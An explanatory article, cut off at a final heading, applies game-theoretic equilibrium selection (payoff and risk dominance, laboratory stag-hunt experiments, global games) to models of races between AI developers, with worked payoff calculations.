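# Equilibrium selection in models of AI safety races

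## Why one model of an AI race can predict both caution and racing

Equilibrium selection is the branch of game theory that deals with games that have more than one solution. Such games are common in models of competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The players are companies or states, and each chooses between careful, slower development and faster, riskier development. Often two outcomes are stable. Either all developers take precautions, because nobody gains by rushing while the others are careful, or all of them rush, because nobody gains by being the only careful one.

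The payoffs alone do not determine whether to expect caution or racing. A forecast also requires a rule for selecting an equilibrium, and different rules can lead to different outcomes from the same payoffs. A conclusion that competition makes racing inevitable, or that developers will hold back once the danger is clear, may therefore depend more on the selection rule than on the model's assumptions about AI.

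### Equilibrium and four kinds of game

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number for how much the player values the outcome. A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is strict if any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. It is pure if each player chooses one strategy with certainty, and mixed if at least one player randomises. Players randomise only between strategies that give them the same expected payoff, so the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium must leave each randomising player indifferent between those strategies.

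The definition of an equilibrium tests whether the players' strategies are consistent with one another. It doesn't specify how players arrive at an equilibrium, or how each would know which one the others have in mind.

Suppose two developers face the same payoffs, and each chooses Safe (develop with precautions) or Unsafe (develop without them). Each receives one of four payoffs, depending on whether both choose Safe, both choose Unsafe, it alone chooses Unsafe, or it alone chooses Safe. The ranking of these four payoffs determines what kind of game they are playing.

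| Game | Payoffs, best to worst | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Unsafe alone, both Unsafe, both Safe, Safe alone | Both Unsafe |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe alone, both Safe, both Unsafe, Safe alone | Both Unsafe |
| Stag hunt | Both Safe, Unsafe alone, both Unsafe, Safe alone | Both Safe; both Unsafe |
| Chicken | Unsafe alone, both Safe, Safe alone, both Unsafe | One Safe and one Unsafe, either way round |

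In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, although both would prefer that both be Safe. Deadlock has the same equilibrium, but both developers prefer the race to mutual safety. In the stag hunt, each developer prefers Safe if the other is Safe and Unsafe if the other is Unsafe. In chicken, each wants to race if the other yields, but a joint race is the worst result for both. Equilibrium selection arises only in the stag hunt and chicken, which each have two pure equilibria and a mixed one, because the other two games have a single equilibrium.

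### A race game with numbers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a small race that paid volunteers played online. Its rules are simple enough to work through by hand.

Two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. In each round, each company earns 1 if both play Safe and 2 if both play Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and nine on average. The company ahead at the end collects a prize of 100, and tied companies split it. Only a company that wins or ties risks a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the maximum risk p multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe.

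Suppose each company must commit at the start to always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe. Two Safe companies tie, and each expects 50 from the prize and 9 from the nine rounds, or 59 in all. If only one company plays Safe, it loses the race and earns 0.6 per round, or 5.4 in all. Its Unsafe rival wins the prize of 100 and earns 2.4 per round, or 121.6 in all, but keeps this total only with probability 1 − p. If both play Unsafe, each expects 50 from the prize and 18 from the rounds, or 68 in all, multiplied by 1 − p.

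| Own choice / rival's choice | Payoff | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe / Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe / Safe | 121.6(1 − p) | 109.44 | 48.64 | 12.16 |
| Unsafe / Unsafe | 68(1 − p) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Kind of game | | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

Both companies choosing Safe is an equilibrium when 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), which holds from p = 0.515 upwards. Both choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium when 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, which holds up to p = 0.921. Both equilibria exist between those values, in what is called the coexistence range. From p = 0.132 to 0.515 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 0.132 it is a deadlock, because two racing companies earn more than two careful ones. Above 0.921 Safe is the better choice whatever the rival does. The game is never Chicken, because a company would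 have to earn more than 59 by racing alone but less than 5.4 when both race, and no value of p meets both conditions.

So the same race can be any of three of the four games in the first table, depending only on the value of one number.

Within the coexistence range a company's best choice depends on what it expects of its rival. Let q be the probability that the rival is Safe. The expected gain from choosing Safe over Unsafe is then

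[59q + 5.4(1 − q)] − (1 − p)[121.6q + 68(1 − q)] = 53.6pq + 5.4 − 68(1 − p).

The 53.6 in the formula is how much a company gains, before any setback, from facing a Safe rival instead of an Unsafe one. The gain is the same for a Safe company (59 − 5.4) and an Unsafe one (121.6 − 68). The Safe company keeps all of it, while the Unsafe company can expect to lose a fraction p. This is the only reason a rival's caution makes it more attractive for a company to be cautious too. With no setback risk, the formula gives −62.6 for every q, so beliefs about the rival would be irrelevant.

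Setting the gain to zero gives the switching belief, written q*, above which Safe is the better reply:

q* = [68(1 − p) − 5.4] / 53.6p.

At p = 0.6, q* is 21.8/32.16, or 0.678. At p = 0.9, it is 1.4/48.24, or 0.029. At p = 0.1, the formula gives a value above 10, which is too large to be a probability, as expected in a deadlock. In the mixed equilibrium, each company plays Safe with probability q*, which leaves the other indifferent.

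At a risk of either 60 or 90 per cent, the game has the same two pure equilibria, both strict, so Nash equilibrium alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. But at 60 per cent a company must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful before caution is the better choice, while at 90 per cent a 3 per cent chance is enough. Much of the theory of equilibrium selection uses this difference. Risk dominance, for instance, depends on whether the threshold q* is above or below one half.

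The coexistence range also depends on which strategies the model includes. Fernández Domingos and Han add two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe is then not part of any equilibrium they find. A company that plays Unsafe once and then copies an always-Safe rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race at p = 0.9, this carries a one-in-ten risk of a setback and has an expected payoff of about 99, against 59 for staying Safe. With all four strategies available, the only equilibria at p = 0.6 have both companies racing. At p = 0.9, the only equilibrium has both start Safe and copy each other, which keeps the race Safe throughout. Safe and racing equilibria therefore no longer coexist at either value, although the payoffs per round, the prize and the risk are unchanged. The two-strategy version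 is still more useful for comparing selection rules because it has two equilibria to choose between.

### Models with a single answer

Some race models do not have this problem. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) describes an early one, in which n teams can each choose any safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is low, safety choices affect who wins more than capability does. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. Disaster is worth 0 to all teams.

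When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to another team is worth s times the enmity e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

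The feedback in this model works against runaway racing. If all the teams are reckless, winning is worth little because the AI will probably fail whoever builds it, so teams are less tempted to cut safety further. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a rival's recklessness makes one's own more attractive, which creates the second equilibrium.

Armstrong and colleagues derive one solution for each assumption about information. In the two-team example, the risk of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds if each team learns its own capability, and is also two-thirds if all capabilities are public. These differences come from the assumptions about the race, not from a rule for selecting among equilibria. However, when teams do not know each other's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues look only for symmetric equilibria, in which all teams follow the same rule, and do not prove that there are no others.

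A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both sides race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to replace human thinking in most economic and military work) at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives A and the second receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added danger.

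Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings on the cost c. If g exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the countries race. If g is smaller than c, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases, because a country whose rival accelerates bears c anyway and may as well compete for the prize.

Suppose, for illustration, that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that g = 2. With c = 1 there is one equilibrium, and with c = 3 there are two. When c = 3, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival will do so with probability above g/c, or two-thirds, which is close to the q* of the race game at p = 0.6. So the paper also contains a stag hunt, despite its title. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is viable in that case if both countries can settle on the better outcome at the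 outset, but they offer no rule for predicting whether the countries will do so.

Their later version lets the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let r be the probability that a round passes without AGI, C the interim return to each country when both hold back, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If the countries must stick to one course throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when C − F is greater than (g − c)(1 − r)/r. With g = 2, c = 1 and r = 0.9, C needs to exceed F by only about 0.11 per round. Even this is demanding, because a country accelerating alone would have to earn less from its everyday AI products than it would if it held back too.

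If countries can instead respond to a breach by accelerating permanently, the condition is easier to meet. When AGI is far enough away, two cautious countries only need to earn more in the meantime than two racing ones would. Permanent racing is still an equilibrium, on the assumption that accelerating remains the better response to a rival that always accelerates. The longer game therefore has at least two equilibria, compared with one in the one-shot game.

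Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Repetition, pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of AGI-enabled "wonder weapons" all make the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative existential risk. The two RAND papers differ on the effect of repetition, but in both, a large enough shared danger can make restraint possible.

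### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People disagree about which of the two games describes the actual competition. The disagreement is over whether a developer would still prefer to race if its rival were certain to hold back.

Suppose a developer's payoff is 0 if nobody builds advanced AI, W if it wins the race with a controllable system, and −L if there is a catastrophe. A developer that builds while its rival abstains expects (1 − d)W − dL, where d is the probability of catastrophe. This beats mutual restraint only if d is below W/(W + L). For someone who thinks L is four times W, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when d is below 20 per cent and a stag hunt when it is above. People who accept the same model can therefore disagree about which game developers are playing if they differ on d or on the ratio of L to W.

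The usual argument for racing, that it would be terrible if the other side won, concerns how to respond to a rival who races, so it doesn't affect this comparison. In the race game at p = 0.6, suppose that losing to an Unsafe rival gave a company a payoff of −50 instead of 5.4. Both Safe would still be an equilibrium from p = 0.515 upwards, but q* would rise from 0.678 to 0.882. The game would remain a stag hunt, but a company would have to be much more confident that its rival will play Safe for Safe to be its own better choice.

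Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a similar division in a model of two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further progress, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is relatively high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The paper opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

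Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. Amodei's warning, in a World Economic Forum podcast, about what may go wrong "if we're all racing" doesn't distinguish the two games either. Hassabis's answer is more relevant because the question assumed that rivals would pause. Amodei's worry about enforcement suggests a prisoner's dilemma, since enforcement matters most when a player would be tempted to cheat, whereas players in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will pause. A chief executive who intended to keep racing while rivals paused would also have good reason to give the same answers in public.

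Even if the stag-hunt reading is right, it does not by itself justify predicting either Safe or Unsafe play, because both outcomes are equilibria. At p = 0.6, Safe is each company's best reply if the other plays Safe, and Unsafe is its best reply if the other plays Unsafe. Each company earns 59 when both play Safe and 27.2 when both play Unsafe, but if both are playing Unsafe, neither can do better by switching to Safe alone.

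## Payoff dominance and risk dominance in the stag hunt

The two best-known criteria for choosing between equilibria select different ones at p = 0.6. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibria do, which here is both companies playing Safe. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium that is more robust to uncertainty about what the other player will do, which here is both playing Unsafe. Both criteria come from Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which aims to select one equilibrium as the solution of any game.

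The word "risk" has two meanings here. The setback risk p comes from the technology, while the risk in risk dominance is the danger of being wrong about the rival. Playing Safe protects a company against setbacks but makes its payoff depend more on its rival's choice. At p = 0.6, a Safe company earns from 5.4 to 59 depending on what its rival does, while an Unsafe company's expected payoff varies only from 27.2 to 48.64.

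### Comparing deviation losses

Payoff dominance needs only one comparison, 59 against 27.2. It selects Safe throughout the coexistence range, where racing together never pays more than 33.

Risk dominance compares what each player loses by deviating from an equilibrium while the other stays. At p = 0.6, a company that deviates from the Safe equilibrium gets 48.64 instead of 59, a loss of 10.36. A company that deviates from the Unsafe equilibrium, in which both race, gets 5.4 instead of 27.2, a loss of 21.8. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. That product is about 107 (10.36 × 10.36) for Safe and about 475 (21.8 × 21.8) for Unsafe, so racing is risk-dominant.

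In a symmetric game both players have the same losses, so comparing products amounts to comparing the losses themselves. Let a be the loss from leaving the Safe equilibrium and b the loss from leaving the racing one. The formula for the expected gain from choosing Safe, with q again the probability that the rival is Safe, then becomes

qa − (1 − q)b.

When q is one half, this equals (a − b)/2, which is positive exactly when a is larger than b. The risk-dominant strategy is therefore the best reply to a rival who plays each strategy with equal probability. Against such a rival at p = 0.6, Safe earns 32.2 on average and Unsafe earns 37.92.

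Against a rival that chooses Safe or Unsafe with equal probability, Safe has an expected payoff of 32.2 for every value of p, and Unsafe has an expected payoff of 94.8(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.660, and above that value Safe is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

| Setback risk p | Pure equilibria | Payoff dominance selects | Risk dominance selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.515 | Both Unsafe | No choice to make | No choice to make |
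| 0.515 to 0.660 | Both Safe; both Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 0.660 to 0.921 | Both Safe; both Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Above 0.921 | Both Safe | No choice to make | No choice to make |

The criteria disagree over a little more than a third of the coexistence range. The size of this disagreement depends heavily on the payoff for being the only careful company, which payoff dominance ignores. In the earlier variant, where losing to an Unsafe rival has a payoff of −50, Safe becomes risk-dominant only at p = 0.953. So if defeat is disastrous, risk dominance predicts racing at almost any level of danger, while payoff dominance predicts caution.

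### Where the 50/50 belief comes from

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) explains how Harsanyi and Selten justified risk dominance without simply assuming that players toss coins. An outside observer tries to forecast what each company will do. The observer assumes that the probability a company assigns to its rival playing Safe is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and that the company chooses its best reply. The company plays Safe if that probability is above the switching belief q*, so the observer forecasts Safe with probability 1 − q*.

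The players then take these forecasts as their own starting beliefs. At p = 0.6 each company expects its rival to play Safe with probability 0.322. It would need 0.678 to play Safe itself, so both race. In general a company plays Safe if 1 − q* is above q*, which means that q* must be below one half. (Harsanyi and Selten add a "tracing procedure", in which players gradually adjust their beliefs until these fit an equilibrium. In a symmetric stag hunt it almost always stops at the first step, because both players already have the same best reply.)

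The same reasoning shows why the definition multiplies the losses. Suppose one company faces a maximum setback risk of 60 per cent and its rival faces one of 80 per cent, perhaps because the rival's regulator is stricter. The first company's deviation losses are still 10.36 at Safe and 21.8 at Unsafe, while the rival's are 34.68 and 8.2. The product is now about 359 for Safe and 179 for Unsafe, so Safe is risk-dominant. The first company would still race against a rival equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe, but it forecasts that this rival will play Safe with probability 0.81, which is more than it needs to play Safe itself. Under this criterion, making racing dangerous enough for one developer can lead both to play Safe.

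### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a regulator charges a fine F to any company that plays Unsafe, whether or not it suffers a setback. At p = 0.6, the loss from leaving the Safe equilibrium rises to 10.36 + F, and the loss from leaving the racing equilibrium falls to 21.8 − F. The two losses are equal at F = 5.72, and any larger fine makes Safe risk-dominant.

Racing remains an equilibrium until the fine reaches 21.8. A fine of 10 lowers the switching belief from 0.678 to 0.367, so a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or play Safe should play Safe. But a company that is certain its rival will race still earns 17.2 by racing and only 5.4 by playing Safe, so both companies will race if each expects the other to.

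For the same payoffs, the fine the regulator needs therefore depends on the solution concept. Under payoff dominance, no fine is necessary because the companies coordinate on Safe anyway. Under risk dominance, a fine of just over 5.72 is enough. A regulator who doesn't want to rely on any selection criterion needs a fine of 21.8, almost four times as much.

### The case for each criterion

The argument for payoff dominance is that both companies know which equilibrium is better for both. A more careful version uses economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the companies could talk, they would agree on the better equilibrium. Both know this, so they should be able to reach it without talking. Joint safety is then a focal point, an outcome that each expects the other to choose because it stands out.

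Van Damme and Carlsson object that selecting the payoff-dominant equilibrium comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the theory is supposed to start from individuals. At p = 0.6, each company would like both to play Safe, but it controls only its own choice. The shared benefit alone doesn't give either company a reason to expect the other to play Safe.

Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the difficulty with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines, and the two of you cannot communicate. Both accepting is an equilibrium, and the best one for both, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even if they could talk first. A company in the race game has the same switching belief of 0.9 when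 the setback risk is about 54 per cent. Payoff dominance still predicts Safe at that level of risk, which seems optimistic.

The weakness of risk dominance is that it postulates a uniform spread of beliefs, and van Damme and Carlsson call selection rules of this kind somewhat ad hoc. Two AI companies that have read each other's safety policies and watched each other's releases have no obvious reason to start from ignorance. The criterion has better foundations in two-player games, including one that starts from small private doubts about the payoffs. One can also read it more modestly, as a measure of how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand. At p = 0.6, the Safe equilibrium holds as long as each company puts the chance of the other racing below 32 per cent, and the racing equilibrium holds as long as each puts the chance of the other being careful below 68 per cent.

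Harsanyi and Selten (1988) ranked payoff dominance first and used risk dominance only where payoff dominance gave no answer. Van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification for this order was questionable. Harsanyi later reversed the order in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995). His new theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to calculate a theoretical probability for each equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. A modeller who followed Harsanyi's recommendation for the race at p = 0.6 would have predicted caution in 1988 and racing in 1995.

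### Two-player experiments

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim 2020; journal version 2021) pooled data from eight earlier laboratory experiments on the stag hunt, with 970 subjects and 18 sets of payoffs. The subjects could not communicate and changed partners between rounds. "Stag", the counterpart of Safe, was risk-dominant in only two of the 18 cases, and in those two nearly all subjects chose it by the eighth round. In the other 16, the share choosing stag ranged from zero to 100 per cent across sessions.

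Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) contributed three of these games, each with 64 subjects and 75 rounds. All three had a switching belief of 0.8, so neither criterion distinguishes between them. They differed in the optimisation premium, which is how much more the better reply earns than the worse one. Battalio and colleagues argued that a larger premium draws people towards the risk-dominant choice. In round eight of the pooled data, 71 per cent chose stag in the game where the losses from a wrong choice were smallest relative to the gap between the two equilibria, compared with 55 per cent in the middle game and 31 per cent in the game where they were largest. The 71 per cent figure includes a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

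Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen, in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* (journal version 2012), doubted that the premium was the cause, because the earlier design had also changed the strategies' relative riskiness, meaning how widely the payoffs of one vary compared with those of the other. When they held relative riskiness constant, a larger premium had no effect on how often people chose each strategy, but choices shifted sharply when they changed relative riskiness and held the premium constant. Whichever factor is responsible, the switching belief alone doesn't determine what people do.

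Dal Bó and colleagues then ran a more systematic experiment with undergraduates at Brown University. Two players earned 90 points each if both chose stag and 60 if both chose "hare", the counterpart of Unsafe. The other two payoffs varied across 16 games. Subjects saw all 16 on one screen and played them for 15 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. One randomly chosen game determined their pay, at $35 per 100 points.

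Payoff dominance predicts stag in all 16 games, but in the last round a majority chose it in only seven. Risk dominance predicts stag in eight, and it matched the majority in 14 of the 16 games. In one of the other two, only 40 per cent chose stag although it was risk-dominant, and in the other the subjects split evenly. Dal Bó and colleagues stress that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose stag. In one game where stag was risk-dominant, more than 90 per cent of subjects chose it in one session and less than 20 per cent in another.

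They find that the size of stag's basin of attraction is a better guide. This is the largest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still the better reply. It equals 1 − q*, or 0.322 for Safe in the race game at p = 0.6. In the new experiment, the basin's size made little difference below one half and a large difference above it.

Two further groups each played only one of the games and chose stag much more often. In one of these games, stag had a basin of only 0.385. Its share fell from 47 to 20 per cent among subjects who played all 16 games, but rose with experience to a high level among those who played only that game. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the failures to coordinate, because paying subjects in lottery tickets, which should make them risk-neutral, left behaviour nearly unchanged.

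These data allow a rough guess about a one-shot race at p = 0.6. If only relative payoffs matter, the race lies almost exactly between two of the 16 games, in which 50 and 84 per cent of subjects chose stag in the last round. That would suggest that a majority would choose Safe, although Unsafe is risk-dominant. A forecast based only on the basin would be very different, because in the game with the most similar basin, 0.333, only 10 per cent chose stag in the last round. That game differs from the race mainly in its penalty for choosing stag alone, which is much larger relative to the gain from coordinating.

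Players may not choose an equilibrium even when it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment on a two-by-two game with such an equilibrium, in which only half of the subjects chose the corresponding strategy. The race game also has such an equilibrium from p = 0.660 to 0.921, so a prediction of caution is less certain in that range than the theory implies.

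### More than two developers

Coordination becomes much harder in larger groups when the result depends on the least cooperative member. The classic demonstration is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. In each round, a student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. If everybody chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everybody chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while another member chose 1 earned $0.10.

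Every common effort level is a strict equilibrium, and the highest, 7, is best for everyone. But Crawford (1991) recounts in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that 72 per cent of the subjects had reached the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84 per cent chose the highest effort at once, and 96 per cent did by the fifth round. After the cost of effort returned, 84 per cent were at the lowest effort within five rounds. The subjects evidently understood their incentives. Their success while effort was free did not help them afterwards, which casts doubt on the idea that a temporary subsidy for safety work would create a lasting habit.

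Ninety per cent of subjects who kept the same partner reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Under the same payoffs, effort drifted without a clear trend when partners changed every round.

The larger the group, the surer a subject must be of each other member before the highest effort is worth choosing. Compared with the lowest effort, the highest earns a subject $0.60 more if everybody else also chooses it and $0.60 less if anybody chooses the lowest. The subject therefore has to be at least 50 per cent sure that everybody else will choose the highest. In a pair, that means being 50 per cent sure of one partner, but in a group of 15 it means being 95 per cent sure of each of the others, if they choose independently.

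The race game can show the same effect. Suppose n companies compete with the two-company payoffs, except that a Safe company earns 5.4 if even one rival is Unsafe. An Unsafe company earns 121.6(1 − p) if all its rivals are Safe and 68(1 − p) otherwise. These payoffs stay fixed as n grows, which favors Safe, since each company would get less if a prize of 100 were split among more companies. The table gives the setback risk above which each of three criteria selects Safe. Van Damme and Carlsson show that these criteria agree for two players and diverge for more.

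| Number of companies | Risk dominance (Harsanyi and Selten) | Best reply if each rival tosses a coin | Product of deviation losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.769 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.756 | 0.877 | 0.660 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 0.919 | 0.660 |

At a setback risk of 70 per cent, Safe is risk-dominant for two companies and Unsafe for three. The product of deviation losses stays the same because it accounts for only one company leaving at a time. Werner Güth, who proposed using it for larger games, acknowledged that this could be a serious defect, and the minimum-effort results suggest that it is. Payoff dominance doesn't depend on the number of companies either. A race model that uses either of these criteria will therefore find that new entrants make no difference, because of the criterion rather than anything about AI.

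Whether real competition resembles a minimum-effort game depends on how much harm one reckless developer can do. The game is a good comparison if one company that skips its tests can take the market or cause an accident that harms everyone. If customers and regulators judge each company against the industry's usual practice, a closer comparison may be another experiment by the same three economists, in which the payoff depended on the median effort in a group of nine instead of the minimum. Crawford reports that these groups nearly always settled at the median they started with instead of falling to the lowest effort. In such an industry, early norms would matter a great deal, and a single defector would have little effect.

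### From students to AI developers

Subjects in both the Texas and Brown experiments were undergraduates. In Texas, they could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. They chose without communicating and knew the exact payoffs. AI developers are organisations with boards and investors, they disagree about the payoffs, and they can talk to each other in public. They also face the same few rivals year after year, so they resemble the fixed pairs more than a group of 15 strangers. Public communication and repeated interaction should make coordination on Safe easier. Disagreement about the payoffs probably makes it harder, since a company that considers the danger exaggerated may not be playing a stag hunt at all.

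Another difference is that laboratory subjects play the same game many times, while developers may get only one attempt at the decisive stage of an AI race. The criteria describe subjects' later choices better than their first ones. In the first round at Brown, between 39 and 84 per cent of subjects chose stag in each of the 16 games. By the last round the range had widened to between 9 and 97 per cent, with most of the change in the direction that risk dominance predicts. Developers' choices might look more like those of a first round, in which many people try the cooperative option even when the odds are against it.

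## Selection through private doubts about the risk

Payoff dominance and risk dominance both assume that the two companies know the setback risk p exactly, and that each knows the other knows it. If each company instead has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of p, the game can have only one equilibrium where it had two. Game theorists call such a model a global game. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) defines it as a game in which chance draws the payoffs from a given class and each player observes the draw with some error. The paper shows that in two-player, two-strategy games with a vanishingly small error, players who rule out inferior strategies step by step must follow risk dominance.

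AI race models from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to have used this idea. For example, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) obtains a unique racing outcome in some cases from a condition on how firms discount the future, not from private estimates of the danger. The figures given here for the race game therefore come from applying the theory directly, not from a published AI model.

### Elimination from both ends

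Suppose each company's estimate equals the true p plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the companies have no other information about p. A company plays Unsafe if its estimate is below 0.515 and Safe if its estimate is above 0.921, whatever it expects its rival to do.

A company with an estimate of 0.53 would choose Safe if it were certain that its rival would too. But it thinks there is about a 42 per cent chance that its rival's estimate is below 0.515, in which case the rival certainly races. At a risk of 0.53, the company must be 94 per cent sure that its rival will choose Safe before it does the same, so it races as well. The same reasoning works from the other end. A company with an estimate of 0.9 thinks there is a 38 per cent chance that its rival's estimate is above 0.921, in which case the rival certainly chooses Safe.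 The company needs only a 3 per cent chance of a Safe rival to prefer Safe, so it chooses Safe too.

Each company can work out that its rival reasons in this way, which settles the choice for a few more estimates, and so on.

| Round of elimination | Company plays Unsafe if its estimate is below | Company plays Safe if its estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 0.921 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.837 |
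| 3 | 0.597 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.742 |
| 5 | 0.628 | 0.714 |
| Limit | 0.652 | 0.652 |

The two boundaries meet at 0.652. They meet at 0.659 when the error is one percentage point, and the meeting point approaches 0.660, the threshold for risk dominance, as the error shrinks towards zero.

A company whose estimate lies exactly at the cutoff considers its rival's estimate equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects Safe and Unsafe with equal probability. Harsanyi and Selten had to derive a 50/50 belief from an assumption about ignorance, whereas here it follows from what the companies know. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, add that players don't need to work through the rounds of elimination themselves. In their basic example, a player can reach the same choice by estimating the state of the world, treating the other player's choice as a coin toss and picking the best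 reply.

If the true risk is 0.6 and the errors are 5 points, each company plays Safe only when its estimate exceeds 0.652, which happens about 15 per cent of the time. With errors of one point, it almost never plays Safe. Both companies would earn more from joint safety than from a joint race at any risk above 0.132, yet they reach joint safety reliably only when the risk is well above 0.660. Near the cutoff, often one company plays Safe while the other races, and this happens half the time when the true risk equals the cutoff.

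### What the argument needs

The elimination can start only if Unsafe is best at some possible estimates whatever the rival does, and Safe is best at others. These estimates can be very unlikely, but if both companies knew for certain that p lay between 0.55 and 0.9, the first round would rule out nothing.

This condition fails in the earlier variant where losing to an Unsafe rival has a payoff of −50. A company facing a racing rival then prefers to race even if a setback is certain, because a setback leaves it with 0. No level of risk makes Safe the better choice against every rival, so the elimination cannot start from high risks. Starting from low risks, it still rules out Safe up to a risk of about 0.953, but both equilibria remain above that. Private doubts can therefore lead companies to race but not to be cautious if they regard losing the race as worse than an accident. Risk dominance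 still selects an equilibrium where both remain, but the theory that was supposed to justify it does not.

The argument also requires strategic complements, meaning that Safe becomes more attractive as the rival becomes more likely to play it. The race game meets this condition because the gain from Safe contains the term 53.6pq. Chicken does not meet it, because a rival's caution makes racing more attractive in that game.

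Suppose more than two companies take part, and a single Unsafe company spoils the result for the careful ones. A company at the cutoff considers every rank for its estimate among the n estimates equally likely, so the chance that all its rivals have higher estimates, and therefore play Safe, is 1/n. Companies then play Safe only if the risk is at least 0.729 with three companies, 0.795 with five and 0.853 with ten. These thresholds lie between those from Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance and those from independent coin tosses.

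Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish in games with more players or more than two strategies. However, which outcome survives may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed. If developers could choose among five levels of safety, a modeller might need to know the distribution of errors too small to measure in order to predict the outcome.

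### Published risk reports

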